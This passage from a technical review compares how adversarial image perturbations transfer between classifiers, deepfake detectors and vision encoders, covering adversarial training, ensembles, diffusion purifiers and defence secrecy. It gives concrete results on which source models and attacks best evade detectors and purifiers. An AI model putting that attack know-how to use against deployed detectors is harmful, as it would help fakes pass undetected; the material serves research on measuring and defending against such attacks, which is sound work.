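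Inherited weights can't fully explain the pretraining effect, because 750 of the 870 matched comparisons behind it involve a source and target with different backbones, which can't start from the same weights. Networks of different designs evidently acquire some of the same weaknesses by pretraining on the same task and data, and keep them when they later learn to detect fakes. Li and colleagues likewise found that fragile features depend on the training task as well as the images.

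Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar decision boundaries near an image, that shared data gives them similar fragile features, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. They did not measure gradients or features to check this. Averaging over altered copies plausibly removes details that depend on exactly how one backbone handles pixels. But the two attacks also differ in other ways, so testing this would require running CW-EOT without the random changes.

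Overlapping training data doesn't guarantee transfer. Under CW-EOT, attacks between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and detectors trained only on edited faces succeeded 13% to 14% of the time. When the second detector was trained on one of the other three kinds instead, the rate was 24% to 34%. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the variation between individual pairs may be due to chance.

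A model can also be seriously exposed when the average transfer rate to it is low. Mamede and colleagues calculated that if an attacker could draw on many sources, at least one perturbation would fool the target on 64.5% of images on average. This excluded sources that had the target's backbone or were trained on all of its fakes.

This figure is an upper bound for an attacker who can try every version. A detector trained on one kind of fake still has 30 permitted sources, so two attacks produce 60 versions of each image. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 70% of images. The figure shows that keeping the backbone and training data secret won't protect a detector from an attacker with many attempts, though a single attempt is much less likely to work.

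### Do adversarially trained models make better sources?

Awad and colleagues also tested adversarially trained versions of their networks. These are the average accuracies left after the attack, in percent:

| Source | Ordinary targets (78% before the attack) | Adversarially trained targets (64% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33 | 48 |
| Adversarially trained | 27 | 13 |

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models better sources of perturbations that harm other models, and their data support this on average. They also conclude that the harm is greatest when the target is adversarially trained too, but this depends on how harm is measured. Perturbations from adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by 51 to 52 points in targets both with and without adversarial training. Because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate to begin with, they lost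 a larger share of their starting accuracy (80% against 66%).

Adversarially trained sources lose their advantage against some closely related targets. Perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-Tiny each did more harm to the larger ordinary network of the same design than perturbations from the adversarially trained versions did. For example, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell to 14% with perturbations from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 and to 23% with those from the adversarially trained one. An attacker who knows the target's design may therefore do better with an ordinary source.

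A larger comparison by Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives a very different result for ordinary targets. It used nine attacks and 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist perturbations. For each data set, the researchers chose the least robust, the median and the most robust as sources, judging robustness by accuracy under a direct attack. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

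| Source | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

In both studies, perturbations trained on defended models degraded defended targets more than perturbations trained on ordinary models did. Against ordinary targets, the perturbations from defended models were slightly more effective in the first study and far less effective in the second.

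The size of the perturbations explains much of this conflict. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a different team from the one behind the benchmark, tested the same sources at two limits. They used a multimodal model that answers questions about pictures, and changed only its vision encoder. One encoder was ordinary CLIP, and the other three were versions of CLIP adversarially trained in different ways. These are the percentages of wrong answers on questions that every version had answered correctly before the attack:

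| Source encoder | Target encoder | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP (direct attack) | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Robust | CLIP | 0.8 to 2.4 | 28.2 to 31.0 |
| CLIP | Robust | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Robust | A different robust encoder | 6.0 to 11.8 | 23.8 to 34.8 |

Perturbations from the robust encoders hardly affected ordinary CLIP at the smaller limit, but at the larger limit they did about three quarters as much harm as a direct attack. Perturbations made on CLIP hardly affected the robust encoders at either limit, even though all four encoders come from the same original model. Adversarial training can therefore remove most of the exposure that comes from a shared origin, but only for perturbations made on the ordinary model and applied to the robust one.

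A plausible reason is that a robust source model doesn't respond to faint patterns, so an attack has to change larger features that ordinary models also use. A limit of 4/255 is too small to allow that. Even direct attacks on robust models often fail at this limit. A plain iterated attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on only 32.2% of images, compared with 100% on the ordinary version.

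The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks on changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the limit they used for the attack. Springer and colleagues (2021) and, separately, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had found that perturbations transfer best from slightly robust networks. Such a network may ignore the most idiosyncratic patterns while still responding to many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. Awad and colleagues' good results fit this finding, but may not extend to strongly robust networks.

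Fenaux and colleagues tested more directly whether robustness makes a defended model a better source. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlation between a source's robustness and its attack success lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks. But with only ten sources, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also compared models with different designs and training methods and used only defended targets. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding about slight robustness, which compares slightly robust sources with both ordinary and strongly robust ones.

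LGV, one of the nine attacks, gives the source model extra passes of ordinary training, which probably remove some of its robustness. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 source, LGV lowered ordinary targets' accuracy by 89.5 points, while the other eight attacks lowered it by 13.8 on average. Against defended targets, LGV lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 15.6 for the best attack. The extra training apparently made the source more like an ordinary model, so its perturbations became more effective against ordinary targets and less effective against defended ones.

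### How much weakness do robust classifiers share?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a limit of 16/255, overstates transfer. A change that large may degrade the image for any network, without exploiting a weakness that the source and target share. They recommend a limit of 4/255 and count only images that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. They also report targeted attacks, since degrading the image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

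Transfer rates depend heavily on the test protocol. Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimisation (OPS), the best method in the benchmark, fooled three unseen ordinary networks 71.9% of the time when run on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Its success rate fell to 14.3% at 4/255, and to 11.7% for targeted attacks at 16/255.

This fall doesn't show that most of the original success came from damaged pictures. A perturbation can point in a direction that harms both networks but be too short to cross the target's decision boundary, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they lengthened theirs. A plain iterated attack with the same 16/255 limit fooled the same three networks only 6.2% of the time, so the limit alone can't explain OPS's success. But perturbations with the same maximum size can damage a picture to different degrees, so random noise matched to the average size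 of each attack's changes would be a better control.

A second problem arises when the target is robust. Few attacks transfer to it, but few direct attacks succeed either, so a low transfer rate doesn't show that it has different weaknesses from the source. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore define a normalised transfer rate,

nTASR = TASR / WASR_t,

where TASR is the success rate of perturbations made on the source, and WASR_t is that of the same attack made directly on the target. For example, perturbations made on a robust Swin transformer fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 7.0% of images, while a direct attack fooled it on 32.2%. The normalised rate is 22%.

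The next table gives averages for the plain iterated attack. The normalised figures were recalculated from the published success rates, on the assumption that direct attacks on ordinary networks always succeed.

| Source and targets | Limit 4/255, raw | Limit 4/255, normalised | Limit 16/255, raw | Limit 16/255, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks | 2.8 | 3 | 6.2 | 6 |
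| Between four robust classifiers of different designs | 5.8 | 18 | 37.2 | 43 |

At 4/255, perturbations transfer between robust classifiers about twice as often as from the ordinary ResNet-50 by the raw rate, but about six times as often by the normalised rate. The raw rate measures how often the defender's model will fail, while the normalised rate measures how much of the model's remaining weakness an attacker can exploit without access to it. The normalised rate more than doubles at the larger limit, so it isn't a fixed property of a pair of models.

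Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the models' gradients. They marked each pixel value +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient was tiny, and took the cosine between two models' maps. The cosine was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier and consistently positive for pairs of robust ones. Robust models therefore seem to share weaknesses because adversarial training leaves them sensitive to the same parts of the image, as the first-order theory of gradient alignment predicts.

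Among the three robust vision encoders, perturbations transfer best between FARE and SimCLIP. At 4/255, perturbations made on FARE caused wrong answers 11.6% of the time with SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack, a normalised rate of 91%. For pairs that included the third encoder, TeCoA, the rate was 43% to 51%. FARE and SimCLIP both learned their robustness without labels, unlike TeCoA, so similar adversarial training may increase transfer, but three encoders are too few to be sure.

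Adversarial training still helps against transfer. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, even the most harmful combination of attack and source model lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 17 points on average, while ordinary models lost up to 92 points. But testing with only ordinary source models overstates this protection, because the most harmful attack from an ordinary source lowered the adversarially trained models' accuracy by less than five points.

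### Ensembles with dissimilar gradients

One defense is to train several networks together to have dissimilar gradients and average their answers. If aligned gradients cause transfer, a perturbation that fools one of these networks should fool fewer of the others. *TRS* (2021) also trained the networks to be smooth, because its bounds on transfer depend on both gradient similarity and smoothness.

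Its digit classifiers withstood a direct attack on the whole group only when they were trained for both. This is the right test because an attacker who knows about the defence can target all its members at once, but digits are an easy case.

The method takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the input gradients to make them less alike, and the finished system runs several networks on every picture.

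### Varied pretraining

The deepfake experiments suggest a defence that takes fewer resources, which is to pretrain a model differently from the models an attacker is likely to use. AutoAttack succeeded on 2% to 3% of fakes when the source and target models had different kinds of pretraining, compared with 12% when they had the same kind. For CW-EOT, the rates were 6% to 12% with different pretraining and 27% to 33% with the same kind.

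Neither attack was designed to overcome a difference in pretraining. An attacker could train one source model with each kind of pretraining and optimise a perturbation on both. Even the strict test with many sources doesn't measure how much secret pretraining would protect a model, because it excluded sources based on their backbone and training data but allowed them to share the target's pretraining. How much accuracy a model loses by using unusual pretraining will depend on whether that pretraining suits the task.

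### Input purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Simple purifiers blur or compress the picture, while diffusion purifiers add noise and then remove it with an image-generating model. The classifier does not need retraining, but purification also removes some real detail, and diffusion models are slow to run.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They first attacked the bare classifier. Then they made perturbations through a small diffusion purifier that wasn't one of the eight, averaging the gradient over five random runs, and tested them on all eight. The perturbation limit was 4/255. The table gives the percentage misclassified out of 500 pictures that the bare classifier gets right. The last row is recalculated without the bare classifier.

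| Purifier | No attack | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack through another purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 87.6 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Mean of all eight | 7.3 | 16.5 | 79.5 |

The purifiers DiffPure and ContrastDiff removed nearly all the effect of an attack designed without taking them into account, but they lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about five points. Neither was effective against an attack made through a different purifier. Switching randomly among the eight purifiers would help little, since the same perturbations work against most of them.

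The attack's success depends on which purifier is used to make the perturbations. Perturbations made through a simple averaging filter fooled the system with DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures, perhaps because DiffPure removes patterns that the filter lets through. The source and target systems also contained exactly the same classifier, which gave the attacker a large advantage. The results show that purifiers share weaknesses, but an attacker who didn't know the classifier either would probably succeed less often.

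The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests defended systems with perturbations made on an ordinary, unpurified ResNet-50 at the larger limit of 16/255. Besides DiffPure, it includes an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture), and two networks trained to clean up pictures, HGD and NRP. These are the percentages misclassified:

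| Defence | Ten-step attack | Momentum | Maximin Expected Flatness | Distribution Relevant Attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 70.8 | 60.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 85.7 | 69.4 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 58.5 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 75.3 | 88.9 |

DiffPure looks excellent against the older attacks but nearly useless against OPS, even though OPS doesn't use a purifier. Adversarial training held up best against OPS, with an error rate only about 21 points above the 40% seen under the weakest attacks. Perturbations that survive many random changes to the image and the network may also survive purification, which would explain why a good general-purpose attack works so well.

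The targeted form of OPS also produced the chosen label in 48% of cases on average against the five defences, but in only 24% on the seven unseen ordinary networks. Against the adversarially trained network, it succeeded 45% of the time, while most other targeted methods almost never did. This may be because its perturbations contain larger features of the chosen class, which robust models rely on more than ordinary models do. Testing the same perturbations at 4/255 on a range of robust and ordinary classifiers would show whether the advantage depends on large changes.

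### Keeping the defence secret

Since attackers do best with a source that matches the target, a defender might gain by hiding whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which each side chooses an ordinary or a defended model. For one attack on ImageNet, these are the target's error rates in percent:

| Source | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
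| Ordinary | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

A defender who openly uses a defended model faces an error rate of 36.4%, because the attacker will choose a defended source. A defender who secretly uses an ordinary model 22% of the time makes defended and ordinary sources equally effective and lowers the expected error rate to 36.1%. Across all nine attacks and both data sets, secrecy never lowered the error rate by more than about one percentage point. The game assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the target, so hiding its design or pretraining might lower the error rate more.
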